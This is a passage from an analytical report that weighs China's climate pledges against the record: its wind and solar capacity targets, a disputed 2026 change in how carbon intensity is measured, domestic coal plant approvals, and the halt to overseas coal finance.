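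China's earlier climate pledges suggest that it does not always leave itself this much room. In 2009, before the Copenhagen climate conference, the government set goals for 2020 on carbon intensity, non-fossil energy and forests. It promised to raise the non-fossil share of energy from 6.8 percent in 2005 to 15 percent, according to The Daily Star's *China doubles new renewable capacity, still builds thermal plants*. It also promised that forests would hold 1.3 billion cubic metres more timber than in 2005. By official figures, China met both goals early. Forest growth beat its target several times over, but the energy goal was a serious undertaking because it meant more than doubling the share in 15 years. The share passed 15 percent only in 2019 and ended 2020 about one point above the target.

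China may also meet its 2030 pledge of a 25 percent non-fossil share of energy early. S&P Global reports that the target is 3.3 percentage points above the 2025 level, which implies a share of 21.7 percent in 2025. If the share keeps rising as fast as it has since 2020, it will reach 25 percent around the end of 2028, two years early. That is a much smaller margin than for the wind and solar capacity target, which Xi announced in the same speech. The claim that China under-promises therefore holds for capacity, but only weakly for the share of energy.

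According to a summary by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, two of its researchers, Kai Jiang and Myles Allen, think China rarely makes commitments it does not intend to meet. The capacity pledge is consistent with this view but is weak evidence for it, because China could have kept the pledge without trying very hard.

### What did the pledge add?

Chinese state media give the climate pledges some of the credit. China Daily's *New energy targets realized ahead of deadline* (2024) states that solar power grew explosively after Xi announced the peak and neutrality goals. The growth did follow the announcement, but its timing is weak evidence that the pledges caused it. Solar additions rose only from 48 GW in 2020 to 55 GW in 2021 and 87 GW in 2022. The explosive growth came in 2023, when panels became much cheaper.

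The events of 2025 and 2026 are more informative, because the government changed the price rules without weakening its climate goals. Xi even announced a larger wind and solar target in September 2025. Solar construction still fell by more than half. Investors evidently cared more about what they would earn per unit of electricity than about the national target.

The 1,200 GW target itself therefore probably added almost no capacity, because it was too low to force anyone to build and companies passed it when they had strong commercial reasons to build anyway. Nobody has a good way to measure the effect of the wider climate programme. Xi announced the first 100 GW of desert bases in October 2021, a year after the neutrality pledge, and he might not have done so without that pledge. The pledges may also have reassured provincial officials and state banks that Beijing would keep supporting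 the industry. But these effects would have added capacity only if the government would otherwise have lost interest in an industry it had been promoting for a decade.

### Capacity and electricity

Capacity is the most a plant can produce at any moment, and solar panels and wind turbines often produce far less. At the end of 2025, wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's generating capacity but supplied only 22 percent of its electricity that year (Xinhua, *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, wind and solar farms with 1,950 GW of capacity produced a little over 1,200 terawatt-hours, while coal plants produced 2,500 (Tang, *Coal power share falls below 50% of China's electricity generation*, 2026). Coal capacity was about 1,260 GW, so each gigawatt of coal produced about three times as much electricity as a gigawatt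 of wind or solar.

Curtailment lowers the output of wind and solar farms further. Qin and Shearer estimate that it wasted 360 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 49 percent more than a year earlier, and that the wasted share rose from 19.7 to 26.1 percent. China's electricity demand grew by 258 terawatt-hours over the same period. In principle the wasted power could have covered all of that growth, but Qin and Shearer acknowledge that some of that power was in the wrong place or came at the wrong hour.

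The official figures are much lower. The NEA reported that grid operators curtailed 8.6 percent of solar output and 9.1 percent of wind output, according to Tuoi Tre News' *China leads wave of clean power wastage as grids globally hit limits* (2026). Qin and Shearer's figure is more complete because they use weather data to estimate unreported losses, but it depends on their model. The NEA stopped publishing monthly curtailment data by province in March, which makes it harder to judge between the two.

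The waste is worst where the megabases are. Over the 12 months to June 2026, Qin and Shearer put curtailment at 15 to 30 percent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, and below 3 percent in coastal provinces such as Guangdong and Zhejiang. There are too few long-distance lines, and the existing ones carry a lot of coal power. Coal generators must also sign annual contracts for 60 to 70 percent of the electricity they delivered the year before, which reserves a large part of the market for them in advance. In The Straits Times' *China's coal power lock-in a sign of green growing pains* (2026), Qin said that the government fully recognises the problem, and there are signs that it is trying to improve matters. Yuan Ren of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the pressure to last through the rest of the decade.

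This helps explain why the 25 percent share is still some way off, even though China already has more wind and solar capacity than Myllyvirta thought it would need. He also assumed that energy demand would grow by only 2 percent a year, and it has probably grown faster.

### The targets for 2030 and 2035

China's 2035 climate plan sets a new goal of 3,600 GW of wind and solar capacity (Hill and Beams, *China's Latest Climate Pledges Fall Short of What's Needed at COP30*). Capacity was 1,840 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching the goal requires adding about 176 GW a year, roughly 40 percent of what China built in 2025. China has built faster than that even in the slump of 2026. Capacity stood at 2,040 GW at the end of October, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), an increase of about 200 GW in ten months.

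The July 2026 five-year plan for renewable energy repeats the carbon-peaking action plan's milestone of at least 2,800 GW by 2030, which requires adding about 190 GW a year. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA still expects China to exceed this milestone by almost 30 percent, even after lowering its forecast. That would be about 3,600 GW, so China would reach its 2035 goal around 2030. Both targets are formally rated "not yet testable", but "met early" is by far the most likely outcome, and it would again be weak evidence of effort.

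The plan also sets targets for electricity generation, which could be more meaningful. The government wants wind and solar to generate 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up 74 percent from 2,300 in 2025, as Patel and Liu report. If capacity grows 52 percent, to 2,800 GW, each gigawatt would have to deliver about 14 percent more. But if China builds 3,600 GW, it could meet the target while still wasting a lot of power, with each gigawatt delivering less than in 2025. Reuters' *China to boost wind and solar generation by more than 50pc* reports that the plan makes its green power target binding for the first time, whereas the capacity target is only indicative.

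The targets for firm capacity, the output the grid can count on when demand is highest, are harder to meet just by building more panels. The government wants wind farms, together with storage, to guarantee at least 11 percent of their installed capacity at such times by 2030, and solar farms 6 percent. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Patel and Liu that this could in theory remove a common justification for new coal plants. She also said the plan has no specific measures for grid constraints or the role of coal, which she takes as a sign that vested interests remain strong.

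## Did China miss its carbon-intensity target or nearly meet it?

China's carbon-intensity targets are harder to check than its wind and solar capacity. Capacity is a count of equipment, so nobody seriously disputes when China passed 1,200 GW. Carbon intensity is carbon dioxide emissions divided by economic output, both of which are estimates, and in early 2026 the government changed how it calculates the ratio.

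Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, so it can fall while emissions rise. If a country's emissions grow from 100 to 110 tonnes while its output grows from 100 to 130 units, its carbon intensity falls by 15 percent, from 1 tonne per unit to 0.85. China's economy grew by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2025, by official figures. With that growth, the country could have met its target of an 18 percent cut in carbon intensity for those years and still emitted about 7 percent more carbon dioxide.

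### The record up to 2025

Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the government promised to cut carbon intensity by 40 to 45 percent from its 2005 level by 2020, and it achieved about 48 percent. (*China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) gives 48 percent as the pledge, but that seems to be the result.) Intensity fell by 18.8 percent between 2015 and 2020. At an even pace, the cut from the 2005 level would have passed 40 percent in 2017 and 45 percent in 2019, so this pledge is rated "met early".

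The next pledge was a cut of 60 to 65 percent by 2030, which the government raised to more than 65 percent in 2021. The same year, it made the 18 percent cut by 2025 a binding target of the 14th five-year plan. Analysts told Carbon Brief at the time that they expected China to exceed that target, with a cut of 20 percent or more (Patel, 2026, *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ mean for climate change?*).

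But growth during and after the pandemic relied heavily on energy-hungry industry. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes the previous year's carbon-intensity figure each February, and its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to a cut of only 12.4 percent, according to Myllyvirta and Schäpe's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Carbon Brief's *Record solar growth keeps China's CO2 falling in first half of 2025* (2025) had already said China was certain to miss its target, even if emissions fell that year. In September 2025 Huang Runqiu, the environment minister, conceded that the carbon-intensity targets had become "more challenging". He blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions, but said China was still broadly on track for its 2030 pledge.

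In March 2026 the government published the 15th five-year plan, which puts the cut for 2021 to 2025 at 17.7 percent.

China missed the 14th Five-Year Plan's target of an 18% cut in carbon intensity by every published figure. The dispute is over whether it fell short by 0.3 percentage points, with a 17.7% cut, or by more than 5. The margin matters because a government that is far behind has to catch up later.

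The revision is larger than it looks because the 5.0 percent fall the bureau reported for 2025 appears to be part of both totals. The whole difference therefore lies in the four years before. The yearly figures imply a cut of about 8 percent from 2020 to 2024, while the new total implies about 13 percent. The government had already published its results for those years. Myllyvirta had only the new five-year total and the 2025 figure, not a revised yearly series, so he could not tell which years had changed.

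### What the new measure counts

Until 2026, outsiders could closely reproduce China's official carbon-intensity figures. They multiplied its official consumption of coal, oil and gas by the official amount of carbon dioxide per unit of each fuel, then divided the total by economic output. China confirmed this definition in its first transparency report to the UN in 2024. The definition covered both fossil fuels that are burned and those used as raw material, such as coal made into plastic. It left out process emissions, which come from industrial chemical reactions other than burning fuel. Cement is a large source of these, because heating limestone releases carbon dioxide.

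The change came to light through a footnote in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), published on 28 February. The bureau noted that its carbon-intensity figure includes emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". According to Energy Connects, it had not specified the sources in earlier years. Myllyvirta infers that the new measure adds process emissions and drops fossil fuels used as raw material. On his reading, carbon that ends up in a plastic bottle no longer counts, but carbon released in making the plastic still should.

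Both changes make China's record for 2021 to 2025 look better. Cement output fell by 30 percent as construction slowed, so including cement added a large, shrinking source of emissions. Chemical plants accounted for more than half of the growth in fossil-fuel use. The share of fossil fuels used as raw materials, which the new method excludes, rose from 7 percent in 2020 to 13 percent in 2025.

Myllyvirta then estimated how much of the revision these changes can explain by converting the intensity figures into emissions and comparing them with data on fuel and industrial output. His figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

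| Change in China's CO2 emissions, 2020 to 2025 | Million tonnes a year |
| --- | --- |
| Fossil fuels, on the old measure | +1,430 |
| Adjustment for cement | −300 |
| Adjustment for extra carbon stored in products | −100 |
| Adjustment for burning plastic waste and for metals | +60 |
| Estimated rise on the new measure | about +1,070 |
| Rise implied by the official 17.7 percent | +690 |
| Unexplained | about 380 |

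The old and new official figures differ by about 730 million tonnes, as much as Germany emits in a year. The change of scope explains about half of the difference.

Myllyvirta's output data support only about 110 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide locked up in products such as plastics, rubber and asphalt, far less than the 500 million needed to explain the rest. Plastics production grew, but road builders used less bitumen, and cities burned more of their waste, which releases the carbon again. Chemical production has also grown fastest at plants that start from coal, which lose much of the carbon during production. Plants that make olefins, the building blocks of common plastics, from coal lose about 70 percent of it. Output of ammonia, which contains no carbon, rose by 52 percent.

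Myllyvirta sees two possible explanations for the remaining 380 million tonnes. Either the new measure leaves out some emissions on purpose, or officials do not monitor all the emissions it is supposed to cover. He thinks China's own inventories are evidence of poor monitoring. They show that carbon dioxide from chemical processes rose by 13 percent between 2018 and 2021, while the use of fossil fuels as raw material rose by 29 percent. Haste may also contribute, because the bureau has to publish the intensity figure within two months of the year's end, while the detailed inventories take years.

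### How solid is the gap?

Ryna Cui, a researcher at the University of Maryland who did not take part in the analysis, agrees that the changes to the method are unclear. But she told Carbon Brief that limited data make it hard to fully verify what changed and how much difference it made. Several of Myllyvirta's inputs are estimates, such as how much plastic China burns and how much bitumen it used after 2023.

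In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges* (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, warn against calculating emissions from intensity figures, partly because the government revises its output data. They also estimate that the cut on the old measure was 13 to 15 percent, more than Myllyvirta's 12 percent. On Myllyvirta's figures, each percentage point of intensity corresponds to a little under 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the old-measure cut was 15 percent, the gap shrinks to about 370 million tonnes, and the change of scope can explain nearly all of it. If the cut was 13 percent, almost 300 million tonnes remain unexplained.

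Official energy data support the lower end of the range. In June 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) reported that total energy use had grown by 24.2 percent since 2020, and that coal's share of it had fallen from 56.7 to 51.4 percent. By those figures coal use, measured by energy content, rose by about 13 percent, oil use by 20 percent and gas use by 29 percent. Emissions from the three fuels together must have risen by at least 13 percent, unless the coal contained less carbon per unit of energy. Economic output rose by 30 percent, so intensity on the old measure cannot have fallen by much more than 13 percent. An upward revision of output could raise that limit, but a 15 percent fall does not look possible on present data.

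Climate Action Tracker's *China's 15th five year plan* also concludes, from the group's own calculations, that China failed to meet the 18 percent target. Myllyvirta is therefore not the only source for the finding that China missed by a wide margin on the old measure. The claim that hundreds of millions of tonnes are unexplained depends much more on his estimates.

### Better accounting or a convenient change?

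The wider scope has advantages. *China's greenhouse gas budget during 2000–2023* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that energy accounted for 87.4 percent of China's carbon dioxide emissions, so a measure confined to fuel misses about an eighth of the total. The think tank's specialists point out that clean electricity alone cannot remove process emissions. Cement makers have to use less clinker (the ingredient whose production releases the carbon dioxide), produce less cement, or capture the gas. Local governments now have a binding target that covers such emissions for the first time. The specialists also see the change as preparation for a cap on total emissions.

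Their case is weaker on chemicals. They welcome the new measure for bringing the coal-to-chemicals industry under control, but they also say the old one already counted fossil fuels used as raw material. If Myllyvirta is right about the new scope, the industry now faces a looser limit, and its emissions could keep climbing while provinces officially meet their targets.

The specialists acknowledge that the timing makes the 2021–2025 result look closer to the target, but argue that it is logical for a regulator to add a sector while it is shrinking, because any later rebound in cement would then count against the targets. That is a good reason to use the new measure from 2026 onwards, but it does not explain why the government also applied it to 2021–2025, when officials had worked towards a target set under the old measure.

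A few years earlier, the government had changed a related measure, energy intensity (the energy used per unit of output), which was a main target of earlier plans. In 2023 or 2024 (Patel and Myllyvirta give different years), regulators stopped counting non-fossil energy and fossil fuels used as raw material. In 2025 total energy use grew by 3.5 percent and the economy by 5.0 percent, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.4 percent. After making both deductions, the National Bureau of Statistics of China reported a fall of 5.1 percent.

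Leaving out non-fossil energy fixed a fault that had penalised Guangxi for its clean power. Leaving out raw materials is harder to defend on climate grounds, and Myllyvirta thinks it gave a major incentive to expand the chemical industry. In both measures, a sensible correction came with a convenient one, and officials could give the sensible one as the reason for the whole change.

Officials have given hardly any public reason for the revision. The planning agency and the environment ministry did not immediately answer faxed questions about the carbon measure in May, according to The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth*. The footnote remains the main official description. Myllyvirta told Patel the revision was "opportunistic", and he and Schäpe write that China's leaders decided to meet the target by revising past data instead of making more effort. That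 goes slightly too far, since the revised figure still falls 0.3 points short, and officials who simply wanted to announce a success would probably have closed that gap.

### What the change does to the 2030 pledge

The new measure has a bigger effect on the pledge to cut carbon intensity to more than 65 percent below its 2005 level by 2030. If the 2005 level is 100, China must get below 35. Intensity was about 52 in 2020, based on the official cut of about 48 percent. This is consistent with Myllyvirta's earlier estimate that a 12 percent cut in 2021–2025 left a cut of about 23 percent for 2026–2030, since those two cuts end at 35 only if the starting point was a little under 52.

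| | Using the yearly figures | Using the March 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in 2021–2025 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Level in 2025 (2005 = 100) | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Further cut needed by 2030 to reach 35 | 23% | 18% |
| Change in emissions which that allows, 2025 to 2030 | fall of 2 to 4% | rise of 2 to 4% |
| Level in 2030 after a 17% cut | 37.8 | 35.5 |

The emissions row assumes economic growth of 4.5 to 5 percent a year, as Myllyvirta and Schäpe do. Most importantly, the new figures allow China to keep its pledge while emitting more in 2030 than in 2025, whereas under the old figures it had to emit less.

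*China unveils plan for faster green transition* (Li, 2026) reports that the national climate plan of July 2026 keeps the 15th plan's target of a 17 percent cut in carbon intensity. On the old figures, that cut would leave intensity about 62 percent below its 2005 level, clearly missing the pledge. On the new figures, the reduction would be 64.5 percent, just short of it, although the government insists that its plans will deliver the pledge.

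This arithmetic mixes the two measures. The 48 percent cut up to 2020 uses the old measure, the 17.7 percent uses the new one, and even the 12.4 percent includes one year on the new scope. Nobody outside the government knows how far intensity fell between 2005 and 2020 on the new measure. If it fell 49 percent, a 17 percent cut is enough, so the half-point shortfall in the right-hand column is too small to mean anything. The difference between needing a 23 percent cut and an 18 percent cut is much larger, and it would probably remain if the calculation used one measure throughout.

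It is too early to tell whether China will keep the pledge, but it may do so under either method of calculation. Its emissions have been roughly flat since early 2024, and a fall of a few percent by 2030 would meet the target even under the old method, though the target no longer requires that decline.

The think tank's specialists reply that the domestic measure cannot change the international pledge, because China reports its progress to the UN using national inventories. They make the same point about the pledge to peak emissions, where Myllyvirta fears that gaps in the accounting could let China claim a peak while its real emissions still grow. This defence is weakened by the slow release of inventories and by outsiders' distrust of their coverage of the chemical industry. China's latest inventory is for 2021 and appeared about three years later. At that pace, the 2030 inventory would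 not appear until about 2033. UN rules also let each country define its own target.

### Meeting a target by redefining it

When a government sets a target, measures the result and reports it, it can change the outcome at any of these steps, and changing the measurement requires nothing of industry. Cui told Carbon Brief that ambiguous definitions between setting a target and tracking it leave "room for manipulation". Even officials who don't intend to deceive will find it easier to choose a favorable method from several defensible ones than to tell their superiors about a shortfall.

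Analysts caught this revision because China publishes so much other data. The yearly intensity figures showed what the bureau had previously reported, and its fuel consumption data gave a rough check on those figures. Myllyvirta used statistics on cement, plastics and ammonia to test whether the new scope could account for the change. If the government had published only the final 17.7 percent, outsiders could hardly have known that anything had changed. Such checks depend on the continued release of data, and officials can withdraw a series when they choose. In March 2026, for example, the energy regulator decided to stop publishing monthly curtailment by province.

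A government can improve a measure without raising suspicion by announcing the change in advance, publishing the old and new series side by side for a few years, and judging each target by the measure in force when it was set. China did none of this in 2026. It could still publish the old series, most obviously in its second transparency report to the UN, due by the end of 2026. Its first report, which the State Council authorised in December 2024, used the old definition. If the second also uses it to measure progress towards the 65 percent pledge, the think tank's specialists will have been right that the change was only domestic. If the second uses the new definition without an overlapping series, the government will have redefined its international pledge as well.

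## Did China keep its promises to limit coal at home and abroad?

Accounting disputes like the one over carbon intensity matter much less for coal plants. In April 2021, at an online climate summit hosted by the United States, Xi promised that China would strictly control new coal power projects, strictly limit the growth in coal use until 2025, and phase coal use down from 2026 to 2030. That September, he told the UN General Assembly that China would "not build new coal-fired power projects abroad".

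The same leader made both pledges to limit coal within five months of each other, and neither contained a figure. Within two years, Chinese officials were approving coal plants at home at the fastest pace in a decade, while the state banks had stopped financing new ones abroad.

### Coal plants at home since 2021

A developer proposes a coal plant, a provincial government permits it, and builders start construction. The plant is commissioned when it begins regular operation and retired when its owner closes it for good. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks every coal unit of 30 megawatts or more worldwide, works with CREA to count the capacity at each stage. Permits are the best test of the April promise because officials decide on them directly, while commissioning mostly reflects permits granted two or three years earlier.

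| China's coal power capacity (GW) | Proposed or revived | Permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 146 | over 100 |
| 2023 | 117 | 113 |
| 2024 | 69 | 67 |
| 2025 | 161 | 45 |
| January to June 2026 | 90 | 8.6 |

The figures for proposals up to 2024 come from Patel (2025), *China's construction of new coal-power plants 'reached 10-year high' in 2024*, and the 2023 permit figure comes from MERICS. The 2024 permit figure may be too low, because Patel's wording could also mean that officials permitted 67 GW in the second half of the year alone, after 9 GW in the first.

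Construction followed the permits. Builders started or resumed work on 84 GW of coal power in 2015 but only 32 GW in 2021, so for a few months Xi's promise seemed to fit the trend. Starts and resumptions then rose to 98 GW in 2024, the most in ten years, before falling to 83 GW in 2025. *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) reports that 78 GW was commissioned in 2025, also a ten-year high. India, which has the world's second-largest coal fleet, added about that much net capacity in the decade to 2024.

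In the first half of 2026, China commissioned 30 GW of coal power, the most in any first half since 2016, and started building 25 GW. (Qin and Shearer use 25.8 GW for the commissioned capacity in one calculation, but 30 GW fits the 43 percent rise they report from 21 GW a year earlier.) At the end of June, a further 274 GW, equal to 22 percent of the existing fleet, had permits or was under construction. The fleet could keep growing for several years even if officials approved no more plants.

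The only hopeful figure is the number of permits, which fell 63 percent from a year earlier. Qin and Shearer think closer scrutiny under the April 2026 fossil fuel policy may be the reason. But permits were just as low in the first half of 2024 and then rebounded, and developers are still proposing many plants. Full-year figures for 2026 will be a better guide to whether the drop will last.

Owners have closed few old coal plants. Retirements fell from around 13 GW in 2020 to 2.5 GW in 2024, and came to 2.7 GW in the first half of 2026. The National Energy Administration had set a goal of retiring 30 GW between 2021 and 2025. By mid-2025 Global Energy Monitor (2025) had counted only 16 GW, which pointed to a clear miss. Qin and colleagues later wrote that the capacity taken offline had come close to 30 GW and might pass it, depending on definitions and late announcements by provinces. Much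 of that capacity is in units that officials can reasonably call closed, but that owners have kept intact so they can restart them in an emergency. Even a full 30 GW would have offset less than half of the coal capacity China commissioned in 2025 alone.

### Did coal use stop growing?

China's record is a little better on coal use, a separate part of the April promise. Coal use rose 13 percent between 2020 and 2025, roughly half as fast as total energy use. Growth had almost stopped by 2025, when China used 4.76 billion tonnes, 0.1 percent more than in 2024, according to China Daily's *Coal use reaching peak plateau amid green goals* (2026), which draws on a report by a state-linked planning institute.

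The total barely changed because chemical plants' increased use offset cuts elsewhere. Power stations, which burn about 63 percent of the coal, used 2 percent less. Steelmakers, which burn about 15 percent, and makers of building materials, which burn about 6 percent, also used less as construction slowed. Chemical plants used over 10 percent more.

Xi gave no number for the strict limit he promised, so nobody can prove that China breached it. But a listener in 2021 would hardly have expected growth of 2.4 percent a year after such a promise. Most of the slowdown came at the end of the period, when wind and solar power had grown enough to cover new demand.

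The last part of the promise, to phase coal use down from 2026 to 2030, has already softened. In its five-year plan for coal, published in August 2026, the government aims for coal use to peak at some point in those five years. Patel (2026), in *What does China's 15th five-year plan for coal mean for climate action?*, notes that the plan gives no peak year, although government-affiliated organisations had earlier suggested a peak before 2027. Planners call coal a "foundational" energy source, and the state-linked institute expects a "peak plateau". China could meet the 2026 plan's goal even if coal use rose until 2029 and dipped in 2030, which few people would call a phase-down.

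Coal use may fall sooner than the plan requires. China's combined coal output and imports fell by 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Sun Chuanwang, an economist at Xiamen University, expects coal use to fall over the full year, according to Global Times' *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). The Global Carbon Project, however, projects a slight rise in coal emissions. Power generation from coal and gas was 0.1 percent lower in the first ten months than a year earlier, after four monthly falls in a row. A cold snap could reverse this by December, according to The Business Times' *China's fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026).

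### Why officials approved so many plants

A few months after Xi's April speech, power shortages hit 20 provinces, according to The Straits Times. Local governments responded by approving about two new coal plants a week in 2022 and 2023. The shortages are the most convincing explanation for the surge in permits because the surge began so soon after them.

Qin and colleagues doubt that new plants were the right response, because in their analysis the main problem in 2021 was an inflexible power system rather than a lack of generating capacity. Coal and gas prices had also surged, and another plant would not make fuel cheaper. But officials who had just lived through blackouts had little reason to risk more by not building, since people notice a blackout immediately and an unnecessary plant may never cause its sponsor any trouble.

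Provinces could act on this fear because they can approve coal and gas plants, within national planning limits. Xi's promise committed the central government, but keeping it depended on about thirty provincial governments, many of which wanted the investment and jobs. Greenpeace (2025) found that between 2020 and June 2025 only Jilin, in the north-east, reduced its coal capacity. In five provinces, including the coal-rich regions of Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Shanxi, capacity grew by over 20 percent.

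Mining companies had their own reasons to build coal plants. Companies with coal mines financed more than three-quarters of the plants that officials newly approved in 2024, according to Patel's 2025 article. The climate goals may even have encouraged them, because if national coal demand is about to peak, a mining company can protect its sales by owning a power station that buys its coal.

Developers responded similarly to expected restrictions in 2025, when they proposed a record 161 GW of coal capacity. CREA and Global Energy Monitor interpret this as a rush to get projects approved before tighter climate rules arrived. In *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026), Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor says proposals matter because about two-thirds of the coal capacity that developers have proposed in China since 2014 is either running or still in the pipeline.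 Elsewhere, about two-thirds never reaches construction.

Payments for standby capacity have kept weak plants in business. Since 2024, coal plants have received a fixed sum for each kilowatt they keep available, whether or not they run. These payments totaled more than 100 billion yuan (14 billion dollars) in 2024. From 2026, the minimum is 165 yuan per kilowatt per year, half of a standard plant's fixed costs, so a one-gigawatt plant earns at least 165 million yuan (about 23 million dollars) before selling any electricity. Industrial and commercial users fund the payments through their power bills.

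The payments depend on a plant's size and hardly at all on how well it balances the grid. In 2025 China completed 52 coal units of one gigawatt or more, which run best at steady output and adjust poorly to changes in wind and solar power. Qin and colleagues compare two provinces with the same payment rate. In Qinghai, which has few coal units and uses them heavily for balancing, the charge on consumers is about 0.5 fen (hundredths of a yuan) per kilowatt-hour. In Henan, which has far more coal capacity but needs it less for balancing, the charge is about 3.6 fen.

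These payments cannot explain much of the 2022–2023 boom, because the government only announced them in November 2023. Developers may have expected some form of support, but the shortages better explain those permits. The payments do more to explain why developers later kept proposing plants and owners kept old ones open, even though each plant was running less.

The war on Iran has since strengthened the energy-security argument, because China mines most of its own coal and does not need the Strait of Hormuz to transport it. Analysts told Patel that the August plan reinforces coal's role as a cheap, secure source of energy. But the crisis did not cause the rise in coal power in early 2026. Qin and Shearer point out that total coal supply fell during those months.

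### Are the new plants only backup?

Defenders of the new plants say the plants are meant to support wind and solar power. Coal plants can generate electricity when wind and solar can't, such as on a still winter evening. If so, China can add coal capacity while burning less coal, and the number of new plants is a poor guide to emissions. More than 60 percent of newly permitted projects carried labels such as "regulation" or "support", according to S&P Global (2025). China Daily's *Integration of coal, new energy steers green push* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also point to older plants refitted to change their output faster.

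The generation figures partly support this. Coal supplied 49.7 percent of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, compared with nearly 70 percent a decade ago. This was the first time its share had fallen below half in the first six months of a year. In 2025 coal capacity grew by 6 percent while coal plants' output fell by 1.2 percent, according to *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026). The average coal plant ran for 1,998 hours in the first half of 2026, about 3 percent less than a year earlier. Each new plant therefore does not add a proportional amount of emissions.

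But coal's share of electricity can fall while its output rises if total demand grows. Coal power generation rose by 3.4 percent in the first half of 2026, while grid operators wasted more wind and solar power than a year before. If coal plants had served only as backup, they would have cut their output more often so the grid could use that power.

The plans and contracts for coal plants look even less like backup. Developers of many newly approved plants expected to run them for more than 4,800 hours a year, compared with the 4,685 hours that the average plant ran in 2023, the year of the highest coal generation in a decade. From 2023 to 2025, the government required coal plants to sign annual contracts for at least 80 percent of the previous year's output. The 2026 floor is only 60 to 70 percent, but Qin and Shearer estimate that it still covers 3,260 to 3,800 terawatt-hours. Spread over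 the whole coal fleet, that is about 2,600 to 3,000 hours a year per plant, which is a lot for plants meant to run only in emergencies.

Capacity payments made up about 5 percent of coal plants' revenue in 2024, and Qin and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2026 reform will raise this to only about 8 percent. Owners still earn almost all their money by selling electricity, so they have reason to resist running their plants less. Qin and Shearer (2025) judged in *Coal is losing ground, but not letting go* that China had not meaningfully carried out its 2022 commitment to move coal into a flexible, supporting role.

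Coal plants are increasingly becoming backup because cheap renewable power is taking their market, though the rules still treat them as ordinary suppliers. If the whole pipeline enters operation and coal generation stays at its 2025 level, average running time would fall to about 3,680 hours a year by 2030. This could limit the damage to the climate, but at considerable expense. It would also do little to fulfil the April promise, because Xi said that China would strictly control new projects, however much the plants run. China had other forms of backup too. In 2025 it added about 74 GW of energy storage, nearly as much as the coal capacity it commissioned.

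### A verdict on the April promise

China did not keep its promise to strictly control new coal power projects. The promise set no numerical limit, but China permitted more than 100 GW in each of the two years after the speech, which was not strict control in any ordinary sense. The central government tightened its language in 2026 and may be regaining control of permits, but this came after the period Xi's promise covered.

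China met its promise to limit growth in coal use until 2025 in part or on a narrow reading. That rating is generous, because it relies on near-zero growth in 2025 and on the promise having set no numerical limit. The phase-down promised for 2026–2030 cannot be tested yet. The goal for retiring coal units, which came from the energy regulator and not from Xi, was met in part or on a narrow reading if units kept in reserve count as retired, and missed if they do not.

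### Coal plants abroad

People have read Xi's one-sentence September promise in two ways. He said that China would not "build" new coal plants abroad, but *No New Coal*, by Morro, Ratan and colleagues, describes this as a pledge to stop financing them, as do many news reports. The difference matters because a private Chinese company can build a plant with its own money. Xi also did not say what counted as new, or whether the promise covered captive coal plants, which supply a factory or industrial park directly rather than the public grid.

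*Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025) tracks the projects. When Xi spoke, 103 Chinese-backed coal plants, totalling 102 GW, were planned or under construction outside China. The table shows the status of projects in July 2025, including those added to the list later.

| Chinese-backed coal plants abroad, July 2025 | Capacity (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| Cancelled since the pledge | 59.3 |
| Operating | 30.9 |
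| Under construction | 12.1 |
| Permitted, construction not started | 4.7 |
| Planned, without a permit | 14.6 |
| Built but standing idle | 1.3 |

Plants still planned, permitted or under construction totalled 31.4 GW, down from 49.5 GW a year earlier. The cancelled plants would have emitted an estimated 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, about half of what China now emits in a year.

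Cancellations of overseas coal projects have varied widely from year to year. Dialogue Earth's *China's overseas coal projects persist* reported that they fell from 15.9 GW in the year to mid-2023 to 5.6 GW the following year. They then rose to 16.4 GW in the year to July 2025. An update in September 2026, five years after the speech, put the total at 61.5 GW and the avoided emissions at 6.4 billion tonnes, according to the Thai business site Bangkokbiznews (2026). If the two counts are comparable, only about 2 GW was cancelled in the latest year, perhaps because the projects that were easiest to cancel were already gone.

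The clearest change was in state finance. Nesan and colleagues write that state-owned companies and banks stopped their projects and lending almost immediately. China had been the largest public financier of coal power, so other governments soon felt the effect. The planned Sengwa plant in Zimbabwe lost the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China as a potential lender and has since stalled for lack of money. An official in Zimbabwe's energy ministry told a researcher that "it is hard to find financial support for coal projects now without China".

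The promise does not deserve credit for all 59 GW, however. By Shearer's estimate, about two-thirds of proposed coal capacity outside China never reaches construction, so many of these projects would probably have failed anyway. Some had local causes. In Kenya, a court upheld the loss of the Lamu plant's environmental licence. In Indonesia, residents of Rempang Island protested against relocation for an industrial project that was to include a 2.5 GW coal- and gas-fired plant, and the glass company Xinyi later denied having agreed to build it. Shearer's estimate is an imperfect comparison, because projects abroad now fail partly as a result of Chinese lenders' withdrawal. The promise probably sped up many cancellations and caused some, but nobody can say how many.

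### Older projects and private plants

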